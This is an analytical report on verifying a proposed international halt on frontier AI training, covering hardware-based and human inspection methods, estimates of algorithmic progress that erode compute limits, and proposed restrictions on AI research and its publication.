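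The transcript check is the least secure part of the scheme. A developer might invent a transcript of a harmless training run that appears to produce the right parameters, and researchers have already fooled an early version of the test. Shavit leaves a provably secure version as an open problem. Requiring developers to commit to their data and settings before training starts would partly defend against this, because they cannot yet know what the snapshots will contain. But this is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its data during training.

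Firmware also had no straightforward way in 2023 to distinguish neural network training from other heavy computation. Shavit accepted that some chips would have to be exempt until someone found a way to do this. Many older chips lack the necessary security features.

### Declared and undeclared uses

Shavit's scheme is one way to check what known chips are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides this job into separate claims. In its framework, owners declare which large clusters they have and what they used them for. Inspectors then have to establish that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

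Each of these claims has two parts. A declared use complies if the developer did what it declared and that work was allowed. There are no undeclared uses if nobody is doing secret work in a known data centre and nobody has a hidden one. A cheat will fake whichever claim is easiest, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check. For example, excellent transcripts would be of little use if the owner could run a second, unrecorded job on the same chips.

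The framework covers "large-scale" computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months at 40% utilisation would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the MIRI draft's limit. A method could therefore meet their standard and still miss violations of the strictest proposed limits.

One proposal has six layers of verification. In principle, each could check all the claims on its own, so the agreement could survive the failure of one or two.

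| Layer | What inspectors learn | What it depends on | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which models, data and code the chips used | Chips that the inspecting side can trust | Limited versions on sale, probably open to attack by a state |
| Network taps | What data passes between chips or servers | Readable traffic and a way to match it to declared work | Needs new devices and new methods of analysis |
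| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and similar measurements | Good estimates of how efficiently the chips work, plus checks on declared work | Needs new methods of analysis and perhaps new devices |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Enough people who know the facts and are willing to speak | Quick to set up, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts and declarations | Staff being unable to lie convincingly | Quick to set up, effectiveness unclear |
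| National intelligence | What informants, intercepted communications and hacking reveal | The skill of each state's agencies | Already in use, effectiveness unclear |

Security features in the chips give the most complete information about how they are used, because every other method relies on inferring a chip's activity from outside. One feature, secure boot, makes a chip run only approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. Another feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result.

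These features have a poor security record. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. The features would also need to be much more secure for an agreement between rival states than for ordinary commerce. A company that rents chips usually trusts the firm that designed them, but an American inspector in a Chinese data centre might suspect the designer, the manufacturer and the owner of working together. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after the chip leaves the factory.

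Network taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because the inspecting side can use simpler, separate devices and add them to existing data centres. But a link between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap could keep only random samples. Links between individual chips carry about ten times as much, and tapping them would mean redesigning some of the data centre's most advanced hardware. Even with good samples, analysts would need a reliable way to show that the traffic came only from the declared program. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem.

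Sensors support a method called compute accounting, which resembles checking a company's books. Inspectors measure how many hours the chips were active and work out how many of those hours the declared jobs explain:

explained chip-hours = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip per hour × utilisation)

The weak point is utilisation, which can range from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job and the hardware. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s declares 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP of work in 30 days. If inspectors assume 40% utilisation, the declared work accounts for the full 30 days. But if the owner's engineers had secretly reached 45%, the work would have taken less than 27 days. The remaining three days or so would allow another 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the MIRI draft permits for any single run.

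Inspectors could assume higher utilisation to be safe, but then an honest owner with less efficient software could not account for all its chip-hours. Detailed measurements of power use would narrow the gap, since different jobs draw power in different patterns. Even so, Baker and colleagues think these external methods suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing. They expect that tolerance to shrink as each chip-hour becomes more useful to a cheater.

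The three layers that rely on people need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a secret project of similar size would have many potential informants. Baker and colleagues suggest that employers send staff on regular visits to an office that the inspecting side controls. If everyone has to go, a whistleblower does not stand out. Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's cooperation, and they have often alerted the IAEA to violations.

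A government could respond by using a small, carefully vetted team, which will become more practical as AI takes over more of the engineering. People are perhaps most valuable as a check on the technical layers, because large-scale tampering with chips or sensors would need accomplices, any of whom might talk.

### How long it would take and what it would cost

Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify rules on computations in data centres, but probably could after a few years of serious effort (their summary table assumes five years). Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic and include rapid algorithmic progress and military use of the inspected data centres.

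Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New security features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then replace a meaningful share of the world's stock. The shorter estimate looks optimistic if it has to include working methods of analysis, since a factory might produce network taps in months before analysts know how to interpret the data. Harack and colleagues themselves say many questions about the difficulty, cost and duration of the network approach remain open.

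The available cost figures cover only parts of the system. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing all 20.2 million frontier chips would cost about $600 billion, although the newest may not need replacing. The cost of replacement is the main financial argument for adding separate devices to existing chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of one such design, aims for a cost below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For a $30,000 chip, that means less than $3,000, and ideally less than $300. These are requirements for a future design, and nobody can yet say whether a finished system would meet them.

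Research spending has been tiny by comparison. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one family of monitoring devices in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025.

Some of the components have been tested in practice. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. They used existing confidential computing features to run safety tests on an AI system without exposing confidential material. Inspectors would need to do something similar to check whether a declared model meets the rules. But the participants wanted the test to work, so the pilot cannot show how the hardware would hold up against a government trying to deceive inspectors. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software also helps by confirming that newer chips are genuine, though genuine chips can still run forbidden jobs.

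### Doing without trusted electronics

If the parties did not trust the monitoring technology, or needed an agreement before it was ready, they could start with human inspectors. According to MIRI's summary of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, inspectors could almost immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips, looking for tampering and setting up cameras. Inspectors who lived near a site could also guard the monitoring equipment and watch who entered. The working draft mentioned above relies heavily on such physical security, because its author doubts that seals and tamper-resistant chips alone would stop a capable state.

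Even a resident inspector cannot see what a chip is computing, so the parties might also restrict what the hardware can do. Chips that train a large model together must exchange data constantly, while chips that run a finished model exchange much less. MIRI therefore suggests limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. A site under such a limit could still serve users but would be very slow at large training runs. Inspectors would have to examine cables and switches, which are easier to understand than the inside of a processor.

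The limit would lose much of its value if developers learned to train models with little communication. Harack and colleagues assume that they will, and that they will be able to spread a training run over distant data centres with almost no loss of efficiency. In that case the parties would have to set the limit so low that it might interfere with permitted work too.

Switching the chips off is a cruder solution but much easier to verify. Baker and colleagues include temporary shutdowns among the steps inspectors could demand when evidence is ambiguous. A power meter and a check for heat would show whether most of a large site was idle, without revealing anything about the owner's software. But the owner would also lose all permitted uses of the chips, and the inspectors would have to stay. If the owner expelled them and switched the chips back on, a large site could break the draft's training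 ban within days.

Arms control provides precedents for most of these measures. The IAEA installs cameras in nuclear facilities and puts seals on containers and equipment, so inspectors who return weeks later can tell whether anyone has moved or opened them. Baker and colleagues propose similar cameras for data centres, which usually have security cameras already. Inspectors would check the cameras on site, as they do at nuclear facilities, so the cameras would not need to transmit footage to a foreign government.

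The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed a more permanent presence. The United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union could do the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Inspectors monitored the perimeter and could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they did not have free access to the plants. These inspections were especially useful at Votkinsk, which still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one.

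Perimeter monitoring worked for missiles because a missile is large and has to leave through a gate. It could work for chips too, since nobody can remove thousands of servers unnoticed, but a trained model is a file that someone could carry out on a drive or send over a network. Seals are good for things that should stay as they are, such as a switched-off server, a network cable or the case of a sensor, but a working chip can switch from a permitted job to a forbidden one in seconds without breaking a seal.

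Nuclear inspectors can also take a sample of uranium and measure how enriched it is, even if the enrichment happened long before they arrived. A finished computation leaves no comparable evidence unless the parties have arranged in advance to record it. Cameras, seals and guards can protect the recording equipment, but they cannot substitute for it if the chips are to stay in use.

### Assurance against secrecy

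In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two governments also disagreed on other points, including how inspectors would work, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required such visits.

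An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks uses this episode to argue that better technology may not settle disputes about monitoring AI. The figures of three and seven inspections were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and no seismologist had calculated that three were enough or that seven were necessary. Each extra visit also gave the other side another chance to spy.

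The article draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because a state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it in a later war. This problem is worst when permitted and forbidden activities share a building. Missile silos are fairly easy to monitor because they are large, fixed and distinctive. Biological weapons are much harder to monitor, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon, and the rest of the factory may be full of legitimate trade secrets. A large data centre is as visible as a silo, but as with a fermenter, it is hard to tell what it is being used for.

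Inspectors could learn a lot without seeing any model or code. Records of which chips are available and which have broken down would show how much computing power a country could mobilise in a crisis. A series of reports on training runs might reveal how often a laboratory experiments and when it is preparing something new. Analysts could combine this information with satellite images and data on hiring and electricity use. They could also store it and analyse it again years later with better AI, so a chip owner cannot know today how much it is revealing.

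According to the article, these problems make each other worse. Better analysis catches more cheating but also extracts more secrets from the same records. Owners respond by disclosing less, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the resulting uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspections. The article proposes "filterability", which means that owners should be able to confirm for themselves that the monitoring system collects and discloses only the evidence of compliance.

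Harack and colleagues propose that chips or network equipment in the owner's data centre produce cryptographic commitments to the owner's data, which work like the hashes in Shavit's scheme. Inspectors can hold these commitments without learning what the data contains. When they want to check a job, the owner sends the data to a neutral data centre that the parties have built and secured together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the earlier commitments, so the owner cannot substitute different data. They then run the tests and release only the results, so the inspectors never see the data itself.

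*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a way to check how chips are used without either side having to trust the other's processors. Simple network taps compute hashes and send only those to the inspecting side. The full records stay in the owner's facility, where a random sample is tested in an isolated room. Several independent devices repeat the important calculations and compare the answers, so a cheater would have to corrupt all of them in the same way. The result then leaves the room in a format that both sides have agreed on.

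These designs protect well against outright theft. A single checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes, so a test that returns only "pass" or "fail" could not leak any significant part of it. They protect less well against revealing the patterns that War on the Rocks warns about, because the number and timing of the hashes could still show when a site is busy. Owners could hide this by releasing hashes in batches or after a delay, but inspectors would then discover violations later.

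Inspectors also want to keep some tests secret so that a cheat cannot prepare, but owners want to examine the test software in case it could leak their data. Baker and colleagues suggest strict limits on what a secret test can read and output, which protects owners but limits how thoroughly inspectors can investigate an odd result.

Odd results are certain to occur. A hash may fail to match because somebody cheated, because the software misjudged an unusual case, or because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory. If inspectors excuse every mismatch as a fault, cheats will go undetected, but treating them all as violations will lead to false accusations that destroy the agreement. The working draft calls for agreed steps in which the owner discloses more until the cause is clear. Those steps would revive the conflict over secrecy when the parties already suspected each other. War on the Rocks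 calls it conjecture whether any system could keep compliance evidence separate from secrets against a hostile state.

The article assumes an agreement under which the United States and China keep developing advanced AI and warn each other of large training runs. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor active laboratories at the height of their competition. A halt might be easier to monitor, because there would be no lawful frontier runs to examine and inspectors could rely more on measures that reveal little, such as bandwidth limits and shutdowns. But those measures also prevent more of the permitted uses. A government that refused to let anyone examine the work of a military data centre could still prove that the chips were off, but it would have to give up using them.

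## How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

Even if inspectors knew where every chip was and what it was computing, a fixed limit on training compute would protect less each year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. According to the fourth step of the argument, states must therefore either monitor ever smaller clusters or restrict the research that produces these gains. How soon they would face that choice depends on how fast algorithms improve, and the main estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

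### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers choose a test score and compare how much compute an older and a newer method need to reach it. If the newer method needs half as much, it is twice as efficient. Hernandez and Brown used this approach in 2020 to study image recognition and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or a factor of about 1.7 each year.

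Hernandez and Brown's rate of algorithmic progress depends on the target score they choose. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, point out that early models can reach an easy score by using more compute, so later methods look like less of an improvement. They calculate that the rate could change by around a factor of ten between an easy target and a difficult one.

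The term "algorithmic" is also a little misleading, because these measurements cover everything that makes training more efficient. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data. A ban on algorithm research alone would not cover work on data, though the MIRI draft counts selecting and generating data among the methods of AI development.

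### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Scher and colleagues took their figure of 3 times a year from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The paper draws on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training. It found that the compute required to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, for a total gain of roughly 22,000 times.

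Other researchers have questioned that total. Newer models also tend to be larger, so it is hard to separate the gains from better methods from the gains from extra compute. One critic, Whitfill, argues that correcting for this could reduce the total by about a factor of ten, which would still leave a rate of roughly 2 times a year. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, cites two other figures close to the original: a separate estimate of about 3 times a year, based on open models and falling hardware prices, and a guess of 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

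Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6 times a year by a different route. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute in this way:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the capability that developers gain from extra compute when the method stays the same, and b is the quality of the method. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each containing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by about 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

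The weak point is k, which rests on only four models per family. If extra compute adds little capability, the formula attributes more of the observed improvement to better methods. The first two Llama families give rates of 5 and 4 times a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result less but found no strong reason to leave it out. Including each family's statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1 and 50 times a year, where 1 means no algorithmic progress.

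The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It fits a line through the models that used the least compute for their level of capability, which gives a rate of catch-up progress of 16 to 60 times a year. Catch-up progress is how quickly a developer with less compute can match what others have already achieved.

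These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate leaves out post-training, and its data stop before developers began training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Estimates also depend on which models are followed. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose from 6 times a year to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

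Catch-up estimates may also be too high. Developers may tune newer models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions can leak into the training data. Some small models learn from the output of a larger one, a process called distillation, so their training compute understates the compute needed to create them. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation for this reason.

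For an agreement, though, catch-up is close to the right measure, because someone trying to build a forbidden system with a small hidden cluster will use the most efficient methods available, including distillation from models that existed before the halt. But the observed rate comes from years when large companies could freely do research and train ever larger models for others to learn from. A halt would change both conditions, so even an accurate rate for 2023 to 2025 might not hold afterwards.

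### How long a fixed limit would last

If the rate stays constant, a short formula gives the time until a capability falls below a compute limit:

t = ln(C0/C1) / ln(r)

C0 is the compute needed today for a dangerous capability, C1 is the compute limit, and r is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. Suppose C0 is 10^26 FLOP. This is only an example, because nobody knows the true figure. A developer could train a system with that capability in 100 days on about 29,000 H100s, at the 40% utilisation assumed in earlier sections.

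| Annual fall in required compute | Years until it takes 10^24 FLOP | Years until it takes 10^22 FLOP | Years until 10,000 H100s can train it in 100 days | Years until 16 H100s can train it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Once the requirement falls below 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's general ban no longer covers the run, although the developer would still need approval. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train the system without telling the authorities. The last two columns concern detection. Satellites may not be able to identify data centres with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, and at any of these rates, such a site could train a system with the example capability within a year. After two to seven years, a cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored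 could do so.

The time depends on the logarithm of the rate, so uncertainty about the rate has a smaller effect on the time. The highest rate in the table is 20 times the lowest, but it shortens the time by a factor of less than four. The exception is a rate of 1, at the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, because the compute needed for the capability would then never fall below the limit.

States could keep the same level of protection by lowering the limit as fast as methods improve. The draft's hardware limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to one, at which point states would be monitoring individual chips. This would take 2.5 years if methods became 3 times as efficient each year, 18 or 19 months at 6 times, and about eight months at 60 times. These figures support Scher and colleagues' view that a tolerable monitoring regime could last only a few years without research restrictions.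 In *The Closing Window*, Barnett takes the higher estimates into account and reduces this to "more than a few months".

Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. If algorithmic progress also cuts the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, the cost of that capability would fall almost fourfold annually. A training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

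A steady decline in compute needs would give states time to adjust, but a sudden drop might not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, reduced compute needs by a factor of 7.2. If needs normally fall by a factor of 3 each year, that single invention delivered nearly two years of progress, so an annual review of the threshold could come too late.

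### Whether a compute limit would slow research

Researchers test new methods by training models, so research also takes compute. If a limit left them too little compute for their experiments, it would slow algorithmic progress even without a research ban, and the times in the table would be too short. States might then need only a weaker ban, or none.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) investigated how much compute past innovations had taken. He studied Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were among the best open-weight models of their time and their developers had described the training in detail. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in these models or their direct predecessors. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the combined speed of the chips.

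Many of these experiments were small. The team that invented the transformer used one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. Training all the models for their paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in under two hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any training, often because they performed the same calculation more efficiently and the result was known in advance. Some of these still required many chips. ZeRO, a technique for training a model across many processors, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

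Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various limits. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would capping total FLOP at the training compute of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. He concluded that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. These figures may overstate the effect of limits, since researchers with less compute could design experiments that need less of it or run their chips for longer.

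The innovations may also have required more compute than Barnett estimated. Published papers leave out many failed experiments, and Barnett did not count later work by other teams that tested an idea at larger scale. He also had no data on methods that companies keep secret. The FLOP used for innovations that needed significant training grew by about 2.5 times a year. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would need about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and even much looser limits would start to slow research.

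Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead measured how much individual innovations improve efficiency. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and recorded how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the tested innovations, including the transformer itself, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older type of network. Even after adding other papers' estimates for innovations they did not test, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, far below the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 estimate.

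Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9 times at an easy performance target to 29 times at a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimate a gain of 352 times from switching to transformers. Dividing compute better between larger models and more data adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else they include adds a factor of 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360 times.

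The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. A developer working with 10^16 FLOP would have gained only a factor of about 20 over the same period, less than the factor of 32 that a decade of hardware improvement provides. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Researchers without large clusters might also overlook important ideas, because some methods look unremarkable in small experiments.

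The main weakness of the study by Gundlach and colleagues is its long extrapolation. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, whereas current models have hundreds of billions or more. A small error in the measured trend would change the 352-fold estimate considerably, although the two scale-dependent gains still make up most of the total when they vary the gap between the trends by 25% either way. The comparison may also overstate the transformer's advantage, because nobody has put much effort into finding the best way to train large LSTMs. The study ends in 2023 and doesn't cover reasoning models or more recent kinds of training.

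If Barnett is right, a state cannot rely on chip controls to stop research. The draft allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, and half of the innovations he studied would have been possible under a limit of eight. Researchers could continue on hardware that inspectors never see, and the times in the table would remain roughly correct. States would have to restrict the research directly or accept that the limit would last only a few years.

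Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a limit would last longer. Developers below it would benefit less from existing methods than the frontier companies whose models produced the estimates, and they would find it harder to develop new ones. For example, if a limit reduced the annual rate from 3 times to 1.7 times, the years in the first row of the table would roughly double. No one has measured the size of this effect, which would depend on where states set the limit. At 10^24 FLOP, developers would have far more compute than the 2023 budget in the study and could take full advantage of both large gains it identified.

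The two results are compatible, because Barnett counts innovations equally while Gundlach and colleagues weight them by how much they help. The transformer, for example, provides most of its benefit at large scale, yet its inventors needed very little compute to develop it. A small hidden team could therefore discover an important method without being able to find out how important it is. Scher (2026) similarly concludes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that researchers can try ideas on clusters too small to detect reliably, but need more compute to confirm which ones work at scale, which makes the researchers easier to find.

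The MIRI draft also makes the second stage harder by allowing only approved techniques in training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could lawfully test a new method in a run above 10^22 FLOP. That would slow the search for methods that help at large scale but would still allow much of the work in Barnett's list. This may be enough for a short halt, but a halt lasting decades would need much stronger evidence that progress slows, because even algorithmic progress of 1.7 times a year compounds to about 200 times in ten years.

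### Training spread over many small sites

The calculations so far assume that each training run takes place at a single site. But developers are working on distributed training, in which separate clusters share the work and exchange results over ordinary network connections. This could let a group split a forbidden run among clusters that are each small enough to be legal. At 40% utilisation, about 18 clusters of 16 H100s could together reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days if splitting the run lost no efficiency.

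The draft already forbids splitting a large training run across sites to avoid the limit, because it treats chips that work on the same job as one cluster, but inspectors would have to discover that the sites were cooperating. Distributed training makes hidden sites harder to detect even if total compute stays the same, because no single building needs much power or cooling. Better algorithms make this problem worse, since each improvement reduces the number of sites required.

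Barnett discusses several possible responses in *The Closing Window*. States could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters to restrict the size of model they can handle. They could reduce the permitted cluster size, but would then have to track many more owners. Internet providers could look for unusual patterns of data transfer, though a capable group might disguise them, and intelligence agencies could search for the people involved. None of these would be as reliable as inspecting one large data centre, which is why the draft would restrict research on distributed training, along with research on methods that reduce total compute.

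### Getting more from a finished model

A compute threshold for training does not cover the computing a developer uses afterwards. Reasoning models often do better the longer they run, an effect called inference scaling, so a developer can improve their results without using more training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though it made models much more expensive to run. Ordinary algorithmic progress, at 3 times a year, would take about two years to produce the same gain.

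In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Developers use additional post-training to teach a model to reason, and the draft's limit on post-training would cover some of that work. It would not prevent someone from running an existing reasoning model for longer or finding a better way to organise its output.

How serious this is for an agreement depends on how much inference a dangerous task requires. If it takes thousands of chips, the work will probably have to happen in large data centres that inspectors already monitor. Inspectors would know where to look, but they would need to check what the chips were running as well as whether they were training. If a few chips are enough, the task could also be done on clusters outside the regime. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on only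 a few.

### AI systems that do research

AI systems that can do AI research could speed up algorithmic progress, which would weaken a compute limit faster than any historical estimate implies. They could also make ordinary use of an existing model dangerous, since a developer could use thousands of copies to develop better training methods without training a large model.

The MIRI draft leaves inference mostly unrestricted. That choice depends on Scher and colleagues' judgement in August 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence.

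In 2026 Scher, who co-wrote the draft, wrote that frontier AI companies were working to automate the work of their engineers and researchers. People still played an important part, but he thought the balance would probably shift substantially within several years. He expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. The judgement of August 2025 may therefore not hold for long.

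Developers may also have an especially strong incentive to build such systems. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that the danger of automating research may be less apparent than the danger of a system that could cause harm directly. He expects people to disagree about how risky automated research would be.

These forecasts do not show how much AI systems have already sped up algorithmic progress. Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of compute for experiments would slow automated research, and Scher notes that no public evidence settles the question. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that important gains appear only at large scale, automated researchers could produce many more ideas but, like human researchers, would still need large clusters to find out which ones work.

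If AI systems come to do much of the research, an agreement will need a rule for inference, which the 2025 draft could largely do without. Barnett describes two options. Inspectors could check the jobs on monitored chips for forbidden work, including AI research, or they could allow the chips to run only approved models. Either would intrude more on companies and their customers than checking for large training runs.

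Neither option would reach the small clusters that the draft leaves alone. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, so they would just fit on a cluster at the draft's limit of sixteen H100s, which has about 1.3 terabytes of memory. The leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI are not open-weight, so states could still control access to them through the companies. That would change if someone released or stole a model that could do AI research on its own. Rules aimed at human researchers would then be much less effective, because a small group could have copies of the model do the research.

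## Restricting research and its publication

The last two steps of the argument are that research and its publication should be limited, because small teams can improve methods on hardware that inspectors never see. People often group several different measures under these limits, and only one of them aims to limit discovery itself.

### Four measures

A ban makes the research illegal, whether or not anyone publishes it. Licensing allows the work once an authority has approved the plan. Pre-publication review lets researchers do the work but requires them to show an authority the results before publishing. A fourth measure limits the release of code and weights (a model's trained parameters).

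| Measure | What it can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on research | Discovery, if people obey or the authorities catch them | Secret work |
| Licensing | Projects with an obviously dangerous aim | Harmless-looking projects with a dangerous result |
| Pre-publication review | The spread of a result beyond the group that found it | Use of the result by that group, its employer or its government |
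| Limits on releasing code and weights | Use by people who could not rebuild the system themselves | Rebuilding by anyone with the paper, the skill and enough chips |

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) separately rates how ready the technology is for research bans, the protection of algorithmic secrets and limits on open model release. Limits on release get the highest rating because they face no technological hurdle. Defining and banning dangerous research gets a middle rating, as does protecting algorithmic secrets, because both still need significant work. The ratings exclude legal and political obstacles, which may be larger than the technical ones for a research ban.

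### What Article VIII would forbid

Article VIII of the MIRI draft combines a ban with a looser regime of monitoring. Scher and colleagues apply the term "restricted research" to work that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification, and they list five categories:

1. Better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute required.
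2. Distributed training methods that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed to evade the compute thresholds.
3. Approaches to AI other than machine learning.
4. Advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components.
5. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The third category is included because a different approach might need so little compute that chip monitoring would never detect it. Restricting the last two protects the monitoring. A new manufacturing process could move production out of the few plants that inspectors can watch, and more efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, so a data centre full of them is easier to hide.

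A Research Controls division within the Coalition Technical Body would sort restricted research into two classes, "controlled" and "banned". States would have to monitor controlled research, let the division review it, and prevent banned research. The article does not assign any of the five categories to either class, so states would sign before knowing how much research they were agreeing to ban. The division could later change both the classes and the definition of restricted research. The Director-General's power to make emergency changes also applies here.

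States must not publish, fund, host, supervise or teach banned research. Scher and colleagues made the list long so that each state would be responsible for its part of a project that crosses borders. A company in one country might, for example, hire someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. These prohibitions do not apply to controlled research, so Article VIII would let researchers publish it. Scher later suggested that high-risk organisations submit such work for review before publishing it. He also suggested that they register their research plans in advance, which would bring controlled research closer to licensing.

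Applied work is exempt as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities toward superintelligence. The draft encourages research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

An earlier version of the article, in the treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website, has no such exemption. It restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would make models more capable or efficient. The newer text adds the words "significantly" and "dramatically", but the commentary beside it still calls for a ban on all research that might make AI more capable or cheaper to train.

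The commentary's version is closer to what a long halt would require. Twelve improvements that each raise efficiency by 10% together multiply it by more than three, which is a year of progress at the rate Scher and colleagues assume. A literal reading of the article might allow all twelve, because none is dramatic on its own.

### How much frontier research is still public

The fifth step assumes that methods spread by publication. The transformer spread this way. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. But by 2023, Google let its researchers release AI papers only after the company had had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which relays a Washington Post report. That year, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said his company had been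 wrong to share its research so openly.

Companies have since become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of them and made it open source for four, whereas in 2020 they withheld code about as often as they made it open source. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training duration for several of their largest models.

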